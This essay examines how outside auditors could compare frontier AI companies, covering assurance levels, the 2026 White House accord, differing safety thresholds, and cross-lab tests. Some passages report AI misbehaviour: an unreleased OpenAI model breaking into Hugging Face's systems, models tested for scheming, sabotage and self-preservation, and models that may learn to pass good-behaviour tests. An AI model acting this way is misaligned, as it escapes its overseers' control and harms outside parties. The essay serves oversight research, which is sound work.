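# Comparative auditing of AI companies: common measures, outside perspective and the limits of comparison

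## What a comparative audit is and who audits AI companies today

A comparative audit of AI companies is an outside examination of two or more companies by the same criteria, so that readers can compare the results. It covers frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose general-purpose AI systems are among the most capable available. These companies test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon, and publish some of the results. But each company chooses its own tests and writes its own policy on how to respond to a bad result, so someone who reads two companies' reports has little basis for judging which company handles the danger better.

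So far, outside reviewers have mostly examined one model from one company at a time. Published rankings cover several companies but rely mainly on public documents. A full comparative audit requires asking every company the same questions and getting access to information they keep private.

### Audits, evaluations and third parties

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed vocabulary for this work. Miles Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for seven years and then founded AVERI, a non-profit institute that campaigns for outside audits but does not perform them (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*). Several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test AI models, including METR and Apollo Research. The paper is therefore partly an argument for expanding its authors' own field, which is a reason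 to examine its arguments closely, though its definitions hold up well enough.

Verification, in their usage, means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used to train a model. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An audit may involve both, but it requires more: a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to assure others that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. A university group that tests a public chatbot on a set of hacking puzzles has evaluated the chatbot but has not audited the company, because the group cannot tell whether the company runs a more capable model internally or who approved the release.

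"Third party" is the loosest of the terms. Brundage and colleagues describe third parties as people whose statements are free of conflicts of interest, but acknowledge that today's evaluators depend on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Independence in this field is therefore a matter of degree. They use "frontier AI auditing" to mean third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, combined with third-party evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both depend on deep access to non-public information: models, internal records, data and the testimony of staff.

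### Three questions an auditor can ask

An auditor with that access can ask whether a company keeps its own promises, whether it meets an outside law or standard, and how it compares with other companies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to measure companies against their stated policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. The best-practice standard is the closest of these to comparison, but an auditor can check a single company against a list of good practices, while comparison requires taking the same measurement at two or more companies.

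A company can keep its safety promises and still test its models less thoroughly than a competitor that breaks its own. Suppose Company A has a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. In it, Company A promises a two-day test of hacking skill before each public release, and it completes the full two days. Company B promises eight weeks of testing, with the model's safeguards switched off, before even its own staff may use the model, but it runs short of time and stops after six. An auditor who checks only whether the companies kept their promises will pass Company A and report a breach at Company B. Comparing the companies would also show that Company B knows far more about what its model can do.

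Audits that check only whether companies keep their promises therefore reward companies for promising little. A law can correct this only to the extent that its requirements are specific. If it merely requires every developer to have a framework and follow it, Company A still passes.

### The argument for looking from outside, and across companies

Brundage and colleagues build their case in three steps, starting with perspective. People who work closely together come to share assumptions and keep their doubts to themselves, while outsiders bring scepticism and kinds of expertise that the company lacks. There is direct evidence for this step from the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, two government bodies that test models before release. They found safety problems, which developers then fixed. This shows that outsiders can catch problems that insiders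 missed or left alone, but we can't tell how many the outsiders also missed because nobody has a full count of the faults in any model.

Outside audits can also reduce conflicts of interest. The company that decides whether a model is safe enough to release earns money from releasing it, and its safety team may come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Having an outsider make the judgement separates it from sales targets, but only to the extent that the outsider does not depend on the company for its next contract.

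The last step concerns what nobody can see from inside a single company. An auditor who works with several developers can notice a weakness they share, carry a good safeguard from one to another, and use lessons from the most advanced systems to prepare tests for systems that will reach the same level later. Without shared assessment, the authors argue, safety practices stay hard to compare and a risk common to the whole industry may go unnoticed until something fails. This step matters most for comparative auditing but has the least support. The authors rely on general reasoning and do not present a case in which an auditor of several frontier developers found a shared weakness. The argument is still plausible, because a fault that every company has will look normal to all of them.

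Their argument also depends on which companies take part. Audits take money and time, so if only careful companies accept them, careless ones gain an advantage and continue to put the public at risk. A ranking of volunteers also leaves out the companies that readers may most need to know about.

The same authors insist that auditors examine the company as a whole, and they give four ways in which a correct finding about one part can mislead:

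- The auditor examines the best-behaved product while a riskier model runs elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so that the finding no longer describes the system in use.
- Components that are safe separately become dangerous in combination, as when software lets a model take many actions in a row.
- The public product has strong security while the trained model itself sits on poorly protected servers, where a thief could copy it and run it without any of the safeguards.

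Comparing companies makes each of these errors worse. Two companies' flagship products may perform equally well in a test even if the companies differ greatly in what they run internally.

### Four levels of assurance

Auditors differ in how much they see, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to express how much confidence an audit can give. The levels differ chiefly in what the auditor must take on trust. They grade the audit, not the company, so an auditor could conclude with high confidence that a company's safeguards are poor.

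| Level | Time and access | What the auditor still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; test access to several versions of one system, some internal documents | Most of the company's own statements; that practice matches the documents; that no undisclosed systems exist | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to the inner workings of key systems, decision records, interviews across departments | That the sampled areas represent the rest; that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
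| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine any system or decision | That the monitoring equipment works as intended; that at least one auditor is honest and competent; that nobody has tampered with the hardware supply | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, physical checks of hardware | That nobody has invented a wholly new method of evasion or found an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography | Several million dollars a year |

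Auditors gather a different kind of evidence at AAL-2 than at AAL-1. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That finding applies only to the methods used in those weeks, and a more skilled attempt to draw out the model's abilities might have found such signs. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, checks that the tested model is the one customers receive, and asks staff how they make decisions in practice. These checks can expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but a company determined to hide a training run could still succeed.

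AAL-3 and AAL-4 address deliberate deception. The idea for AAL-4 comes from arms control, where each side must assume that the other will cheat if it can, and the paper says that agreements between the United States and China might one day need it. In January 2026, the paper described AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projected that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. It described AAL-3 as possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, with much uncertainty and only if heavy investment began soon. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

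Comparisons between companies have to account for the level of each audit. If an AAL-1 audit of one developer and an AAL-2 audit of another both report "no serious problems found", this does not show that the two developers are equally free of problems, since the second auditor looked in places where the first could not.

### Who does the work now

Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing as they define it did not yet exist in December 2025, but a looser practice did. Government institutes tested some models before release and, in a few cases, read internal documents. METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its models might sabotage work, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. Outside reviewers also looked at OpenAI's safety work for gpt-oss, a model the company released for anyone to download. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each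 other's systems, though competitors are not disinterested reviewers.

Most evaluators, however, had the same access as any customer. They worked under private contracts whose terms the public seldom saw, and the next software update could make their findings obsolete. They focused on what models could do and much less on how companies governed risk. System cards, the documents that developers publish with a new model to report its tests and safeguards, sometimes did not name the outside evaluators. Brundage told Kahn that nobody forced companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules".

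### What governments require in December 2026

For comparative auditing, it matters whether a rule requires a company to admit an outside auditor and whether it gives auditors a common standard to apply.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The companies promise four layers of checks, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Companies set up controls to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks that the controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses them again, and an independent board committee receives everyone's reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump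 called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it.

The accord had no deadlines, but the companies accepted some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on December 3, where the White House listed SpaceX in place of xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, 2026. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee, but there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

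The order of these dates is awkward, because companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that an auditor would apply. The statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* refers to "minimum internal standards for internal controls", which leaves open whether the six companies will share one set or each write their own. It also describes the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety", which is vaguer than the accord's task of assessing whether controls work. The accord does not set the standards itself, but the companies agreed in September to meet regularly and establish common ones, so a shared set may follow.

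Firms that sell assessments have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors, and Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that the accord needs rules for auditors so that careless ones cannot undercut those who do the work properly. Both writers have a commercial interest in accreditation, but their point still holds, and it matters more if the audited company chooses and pays its auditor.

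The industry may set its own standard. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) described talks in September between leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about a body that would test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the industry body that supervises American stockbrokers.

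Kahn reported in January 2026 that the European Union's AI Act does not explicitly call for audits of how AI companies evaluate their models. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which offers developers a way to comply with the Act, asks those whose models could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. Some readers take these provisions to imply a need for independent auditors, although testing a model is narrower than auditing the company that made it.

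The Code goes further towards a common standard. Brundage and colleagues compared it with company policies and state laws across four kinds of risk. They found that it fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A shared list of risks gives auditors the same headings for every company, but two companies may still run different tests under each heading or disagree about which results are unacceptable.

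California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and state in their report on a new model how far third-party evaluators took part, though they may lawfully answer that none did. New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, likewise requires written safety policies and incident reports but no outside audit. According to a comparison by Brundage and colleagues, both laws fully cover information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour, and leave out social harms. Both laws help auditors check companies' promises by requiring them in writing, but each company still writes its own.

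Anyone reading another state measure for this purpose, such as Illinois's SB 315, should look for two separate provisions: one that requires the company to admit an outside auditor and one that sets the criteria. If the measure had only the first, auditors would check each company against its own framework, so Company A would pass again.

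## Turning different safety policies into common criteria

If an auditor judges Company A only by its own policy, Company A can pass by promising little, so the auditor needs criteria that Company A did not write. These are hard to draw from the companies' policies, which cover different dangers. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Magic's covers AI that copies itself from server to server, among other dangers, while Cohere's is largely about malware, insecure code and discriminatory outputs. An auditor can still group such policies under common headings, but most of the work is in decisions that must be made before any scoring. An auditor who makes them after seeing the results can end up favouring one company without meaning to.

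### Choosing what to compare

The auditor first chooses the unit of comparison, which may be a model, a product or a whole company. Developers' duties apply to different units. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company assesses each new deployment that could plausibly reach a danger level, including powerful agents that only its staff use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for system cards with new models, but puts the overall risk assessment in separate reports that cover several models and appear every three to six months. An auditor who asks both companies for "the risk assessment of your latest model" will get documents of different scope.

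A badly chosen unit can also hide a gap. Gallagher describes an example in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to companies' safety policies. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model, which then scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about new evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on the older model, whose evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week after the update, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on a new model all along. Nobody outside Google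 can confirm that inference. But if the auditor has defined the unit as "whatever customers could use on a given date", it matters much less which model Deep Think ran on, because the jump in performance is enough to call for new tests.

The auditor also has to decide which documents represent a company. OpenAI and Anthropic each have two frameworks, one of their own design and one for legal compliance. OpenAI's compliance document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, warns that the company's two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. Anthropic's compliance framework covers attacks on computer systems, which are missing from the threshold table in its voluntary policy. For most comparisons, the sensible unit is the whole company on a fixed date, with all its policies in scope and a few named models as samples.

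### From functions to criteria

The next step is to list what any safety policy should do, whatever terms the company uses. METR's survey found nine such elements. All twelve policies include safeguards on how a model is used, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, the files that make up a trained model. Nine set capability thresholds, the levels of a dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. Nine give a timetable for testing, nine state when the company would halt a release, and eight state when it would halt development. Only seven include elicitation, which means trying to bring out the most a model can do in a test. METR's (2025) sample framework for an imaginary developer offers a second list, based mainly on the European Union's Code of Practice.

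Counts like these show which functions the policies cover and little else. By METR's count, every company has accountability arrangements, but that could mean a board committee with the power to stop a release or a sentence about consulting experts. The auditor therefore has to break each function into criteria that two people could apply and get the same answer. Whether a company has "adequate governance" is a matter of judgment, but an auditor can check that the policy names the person who can stop a release and that this person does not run the product team. A careful auditor would score these two criteria separately because a company may meet only one.

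If an auditor took the criteria from the most detailed company policy, the company that wrote it would score highest. An auditor can avoid this bias by borrowing criteria from industries with longer experience of dangerous technology, such as nuclear power. All the AI companies would then score low, because none of them wrote its policy to meet a nuclear regulator's criteria.

### Evidence and missing answers

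The auditor then needs rules for what counts as evidence. A policy is evidence of a promise. To show that the company kept it, the auditor needs other evidence, such as a dated test log, the minutes of a meeting or the testimony of someone who was there. Scoring promises and practice separately stops a well-written policy from earning credit twice. The rules must also cover hedged language. If one company "will" pause development under stated conditions and another "may consider" it, the auditor can give partial credit for the second or none, but must apply the same rule to every company.

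Blank cells need as much care as full ones. There are at least three reasons why an auditor may find no answer:

- Absent: the auditor has had access to the relevant records and staff, and the company has no such rule.
- Not published: the company has a rule, or may have one, but outsiders cannot see it.
- Not applicable: the rule would govern something the company does not do, such as releasing model weights for anyone to download.

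If an auditor enters a zero whether a policy is absent, unpublished or not applicable, a secretive company looks the same as a negligent one, and a company that avoids a risky activity loses marks for having no rules about it. An auditor who works only from public documents usually can't tell "absent" from "not published" and should record "not published". This is one of the better arguments for giving auditors non-public information, because they need it to move an entry from one category to the other.

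### What SaferAI found in twelve frameworks

SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management at AI companies, has carried out the most detailed exercise of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 weighted criteria to the same twelve companies that METR surveyed. The criteria come from a risk-management scheme by Campos and others that combines emerging AI practice with methods from aviation, nuclear power and banking. For each of the 780 pairs of company and criterion, they published a numerical score, the supporting passages, their reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so a company that thinks it deserves a better score can find the exact judgement it disagrees with.

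The criteria fall into four dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones it has not thought of yet. Risk analysis and evaluation starts from risk tolerance, which is the greatest probability and severity of harm that the company will accept. The company should then turn its tolerance into pairs of measurable limits, so that if an indicator of danger reaches one level, an indicator of control has to reach another. A company might decide that once a model completes a given share of hacking tasks, the company's filters must stop a given share of misuse attempts. Risk treatment covers the safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks.

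The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling" of 51%, the score a company would get if it matched the best performer on every criterion.

| Dimension | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
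| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% |

The ceiling is the most useful number in the study because it shows which practices companies could copy from one another and which none of them has worked out. Governance has a high ceiling and a low median. Between them, the companies already do most of what the governance criteria require, but seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented anything like a dedicated executive risk officer. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 28%, so copying would not help much. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks.

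These results supply some of the evidence missing from the case for comparative auditing. Brundage and colleagues gave no example of a weakness that several companies share, but Stelling and colleagues found several such weaknesses using only public documents and a common list of questions.

They acknowledge that their scores have limits. They assessed documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scoring also involved judgement, which the 780 published explanations make easier to check but not objective. A score of 34% therefore means that Anthropic had committed in writing to more of what the scheme covers than a company at 17%, not that it was twice as safe, or safer at all. Anthropic has since replaced its policy, so the score describes a document no longer in force.

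### One threshold in three frameworks

The difficulties are easier to see in a single row of such a comparison. The table below compares three companies on four questions about one danger, a model's ability to attack computer systems. Most of the Google column comes from METR's survey and describes the company's general rules, so its shorter entries do not indicate weaker commitments.

| Question | Anthropic: *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4 (July 2026) | OpenAI: *Preparedness Framework* 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: *Frontier Safety Framework* 3.0 (surveyed December 2025) |
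|---|---|---|---|
| What is the threshold? | No equivalent: the threshold table has no row for cyberattacks. The separate compliance framework has tiers for them. | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: does so for unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks from a general goal. | A "critical capability level" for cyber misuse: the minimum abilities with which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. |
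| Which test triggers it? | No equivalent in this policy. Under the compliance framework, Anthropic evaluates models against the tiers. | Automated tests with preset warning scores, expert studies where needed, then a judgement on all the evidence. | No true equivalent: the promise to test after a material gain in performance settles when to test, not which result counts. |
| Which safeguard follows? | No equivalent in this policy. According to Gallagher, the compliance framework attaches no binding safeguards to its tiers. | High: stronger security, protection against misuse before release, protection against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. | Partial equivalent: security for model weights, limits on use, and a halt if safeguards are not ready in time, for dangerous capabilities in general.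 |
| Who decides? | Partial equivalent: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve risk reports and the decisions that follow, with no rule specific to cyberattacks. | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them. | No true equivalent: METR records oversight arrangements, which need not settle who has the final say. |

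The blanks in the Anthropic column are misleading on their own. Version 3.4 of the company's voluntary policy sets thresholds for two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and for the automation of research. METR's survey, which describes the earlier version 2.2, lists cyber operations among the threats Anthropic covered. One auditor could therefore truthfully report that Anthropic covers cyberattacks, while another, reading a later version, could report that its policy has no threshold for them. The right entry on cyberattacks for the company as a whole is "absent from the voluntary policy, present in the compliance framework".

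OpenAI's column looks complete, and the company has applied the criteria in it. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains why OpenAI placed a model at the Critical level for the first time. Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it against a well-protected browser and operating system, and it broke into both. No preset score marks the Critical level, so OpenAI judged from all of this evidence that Astra met the description.

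An auditor would find the safeguard harder to assess. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI determined on August 7 that Astra might be at that level. By then it had paused some frontier training for two weeks, because another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, restarted a large training run on August 28, announced on September 1 that Astra was at the Critical level, and released it two days later, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. Whether OpenAI complied with the framework depends on whether the duty to halt begins with suspicion or with confirmation, and on whether the controls adopted in August amount to a specified Critical standard.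 The public documents do not settle either point, though dated internal records might.

### The same word, different thresholds

"Critical" has different meanings in the OpenAI and Google columns. At OpenAI it is the higher of two levels and the one that stops development. Google DeepMind calls every threshold a "critical capability level", regardless of what reaching it triggers. Meta has three levels and reserves "critical" for a model that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, while Microsoft has four levels. A chart of how many models each company had rated critical would therefore not show comparable figures.

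Companies can also use different words for the same thing. Under Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, a person with an undergraduate science degree has a "basic technical background". OpenAI calls someone with a basic relevant background a "novice", and Microsoft calls a person with a science education a "medium-skilled actor". The three companies seem to have roughly the same person in mind. The auditor should describe that person once, in plain terms, and match each company's label to that description.

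Baselines are harder to reconcile. Companies measure how much a model adds to what a person could already do, but they define that baseline differently. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI as the baseline for its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons threshold. For its threshold on novel chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests a world with the best models of 2023. The same model adds less when the baseline already includes a chatbot. Removing this difference would require a new test with a common baseline, not just reworded thresholds.

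The policies also define the amount of harm differently. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and gives no figure.

### Numbers and descriptions

Most thresholds are qualitative descriptions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the critical capability levels for misuse as qualitative accounts of how a system could help someone cause severe harm. Microsoft defends this approach by arguing that the science is young and that a description can adapt to different models. However, readers disagree about when a model has crossed a threshold. One critic, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found OpenAI's High level for cyberattacks "pretty vague" and pointed out that a model might help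 human hackers enormously before it automated anything.

xAI chose numbers. In its framework of August 2025 it undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, Gallagher reports, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. It later released another model with a score of 49%.

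xAI's numerical threshold made it easy to see that a score of 71.9% exceeded the 50% limit. But xAI shifted the argument from the score to the scope of the rule, and a later result just under the limit raises the suspicion that the company had aimed for it. An auditor cannot convert Google's descriptive threshold into xAI's percentage, or the reverse. The auditor should instead record the form of each threshold as a separate finding, and ask the companies that use descriptions which results would have changed their decisions.

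### Policies that change between audits

Anthropic's policy went through five versions between February and July 2026, from 3.0 to 3.4. Version 3.0 removed the policy's best-known promise, which GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes as a commitment to pause the development and deployment of a model if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if its abilities were still far from the next threshold or the stronger safeguards were already working.

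Anthropic says it made the change because the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argues that if one pauses while the others continue, the least careful developers determine how fast the field moves, and the careful one loses influence. Version 3 therefore separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. A reason that matters more to auditors came from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy. According to Gallagher, he wrote that the old rules had created "enormous" pressure to declare that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, a strict promise can make companies less honest in the tests that are supposed to trigger it.

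An auditor should score the new version lower than the old one for promises, but Anthropic's score for practice may not change. The commitment is weaker, though Anthropic still promises to delay if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic also says that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, has not yet arisen.

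A revised policy can also permit what the earlier version counted as a breach. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists requirements that it missed in the first year. One round of evaluations came three days after the three-month deadline. Anthropic said that the delay had produced better tests, and it extended the interval to six months. The extension may well have been sensible, but it means that testing every four months, which would have breached the old rule, now complies.

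An auditor can handle policy changes by judging each decision against the version in force that day, and by listing every change since the last audit as stronger, weaker or merely clearer. This is easier when companies publish change logs, as Anthropic does. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and warned that without change logs outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company is adapting its policy or weakening it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced changes to the Preparedness Framework, and according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) the company is rewriting it, so OpenAI's rules could easily change during an audit.

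### Clauses that depend on competitors

A further problem is that Anthropic's remaining promise to delay depends on facts about other companies. OpenAI's requirements can too. OpenAI may lower them if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, but the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which also oversees the company, to approve a risk report that relies heavily on the risks other companies already pose.

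Some thresholds contain an implicit clause of this kind. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. Taken literally, this means a model no longer meets the threshold once a competitor's model offers the same help, so the threshold becomes harder to reach as the industry advances. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline does not have that effect, although the company can consider other developers' models when it later judges whether its safeguards are sufficient.

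Stelling and colleagues worry that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry. OpenAI's third condition partly guards against this, because two companies cannot both lower their safeguards and both remain more protective than the other. But it works only if somebody can compare the safeguards. An auditor who sees only OpenAI cannot do so, and OpenAI is in no position to inspect a rival, so only a comparative audit could check whether the condition holds. The auditor should record such clauses as "depends on competitors" until it has seen both companies' safeguards.

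### When a company disputes its own text

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework lists three main requirements at that level, including protection against misaligned behaviour when the company uses the model internally on a large scale. Misaligned behaviour here means harm that a model causes by its own actions rather than at the request of a malicious user. Gallagher reports that OpenAI announced the associated safeguards in the introduction to its safety report, but conceded on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

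According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. The company said it had meant the protection against misalignment to apply only if a model was also capable of long-range autonomy, meaning it could carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction, and that it had no robust way to measure that ability. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text was not ambiguous.

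The text gives OpenAI's reading a little support. The cybersecurity row mentions long-range autonomy in the column that describes the risk, but the column of required safeguards does not include it as a condition. A separate table on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model reaches High in any category, though OpenAI could argue that the table's heading limits the rule. The plainer reading favours the critics. Even on OpenAI's reading, the company cannot show that the condition was unmet if it cannot measure autonomy.

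An auditor who compared OpenAI with another company that year would have had to record either a breach or a pass, and nobody had the authority to decide which was correct. One remedy is to ask every company, before testing begins, how it interprets each conditional clause, and to publish the answers. The auditor can then score the case under both readings and show readers how much the result depends on the choice. The auditor shouldn't accept an interpretation that a company first offers after the results are in.

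### Whether claims this loose can be audited at all

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verification. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) focuses on the danger of losing human control over AI. She argues that companies' claims about this danger are too general for anyone to confirm or refute, that no company's public claims cover all the important questions, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine its overseers. A model may do well on a test of good behaviour only because it learned in training to pass such tests.

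Cotra therefore wants outside investigators to produce evidence rather than check claims. On this view, an auditor who awards a pass today wrongly implies that an established standard exists. Investigators would instead form hypotheses about what could go wrong, look for ways to test them inside companies, and publish as much of the evidence as possible so other scientists can reach their own conclusions. Companies could also learn enough about each other's methods to try them, and common standards might develop from that.

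She is right about the large claims. OpenAI's statement that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm has no agreed test behind it, and an auditor who declared it verified would only be adding an opinion. But companies also make smaller claims that an auditor can check now:

- Anthropic undertakes to share its full risk reports with at least 200 employees.
- OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards), against 59% for an earlier model.
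- OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces worrying activity, and expects its teams to pause that activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30.

An auditor could confirm or refute each of these claims from logs and distribution lists, and could ask a second company the same questions. For example, an auditor could ask any developer how long it takes to stop a model that its monitors have flagged, without relying on a theory of loss of control.

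Narrow claims can be true but irrelevant. Anthropic already commissions an outside review of its own policy about once a year, but the review covers only procedure, not substantive outcomes. A company could pass such a review every year while its models grew more dangerous. Even precise claims cannot always be checked. One shortfall in Anthropic's first year involved a required sixfold safety margin in its evaluations, which the company found it could not measure with its methods.

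Auditors can both check and investigate. They can mark each criterion as confirmed, contradicted or untestable, then focus their investigations on the criteria that are untestable at every company. Long-range autonomy would be a good place to start, since OpenAI made a safeguard depend on it and then could not measure it.

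## Giving every company the same test

Once an auditor has common criteria, it has to use tests to assess companies against many of them. Suppose one company reports that its model completes 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and another reports 60% for its own model. The second model may be better at hacking, or the second company may just have better testers.

An auditor can tell these explanations apart by keeping either the assessor or the model the same. In a common test, one auditor runs the same test on every company's model, so differences in the results should come from the models. In a common-model exercise, every company's own assessors judge the same model, so differences should come from the assessors. AI researchers often run common tests, though few of these tests treat the models as equally as they appear to. Common-model exercises are much rarer in AI, and the best guidance on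 them comes from accounting and banking.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared the results with those of four of its own models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini). The Claude models, o3 and o4-mini can reason, meaning they work through a problem in writing before they answer. Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards outside the models because these would have interrupted the tests.

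| What OpenAI tested | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a secret | The instructions contain a password, and a simulated user tries to extract it | Perfect scores for Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 |
| Keeping to instructions | Over several turns, a user tries to talk the model out of a rule | Claude models slightly ahead of o3 and further ahead of the rest |
| Resisting jailbreaks | 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguises | o3 and o4-mini slightly ahead of the Claude models; GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker |
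| Factual accuracy | Questions about people and facts, without access to the web | Claude models refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer and made more errors |
| Scheming | 13 scenarios that tempt a model to break a rule or lie, 100 runs of each | Almost no difference between the companies |

Anthropic's tests covered misuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. o3 behaved best, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, for example by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

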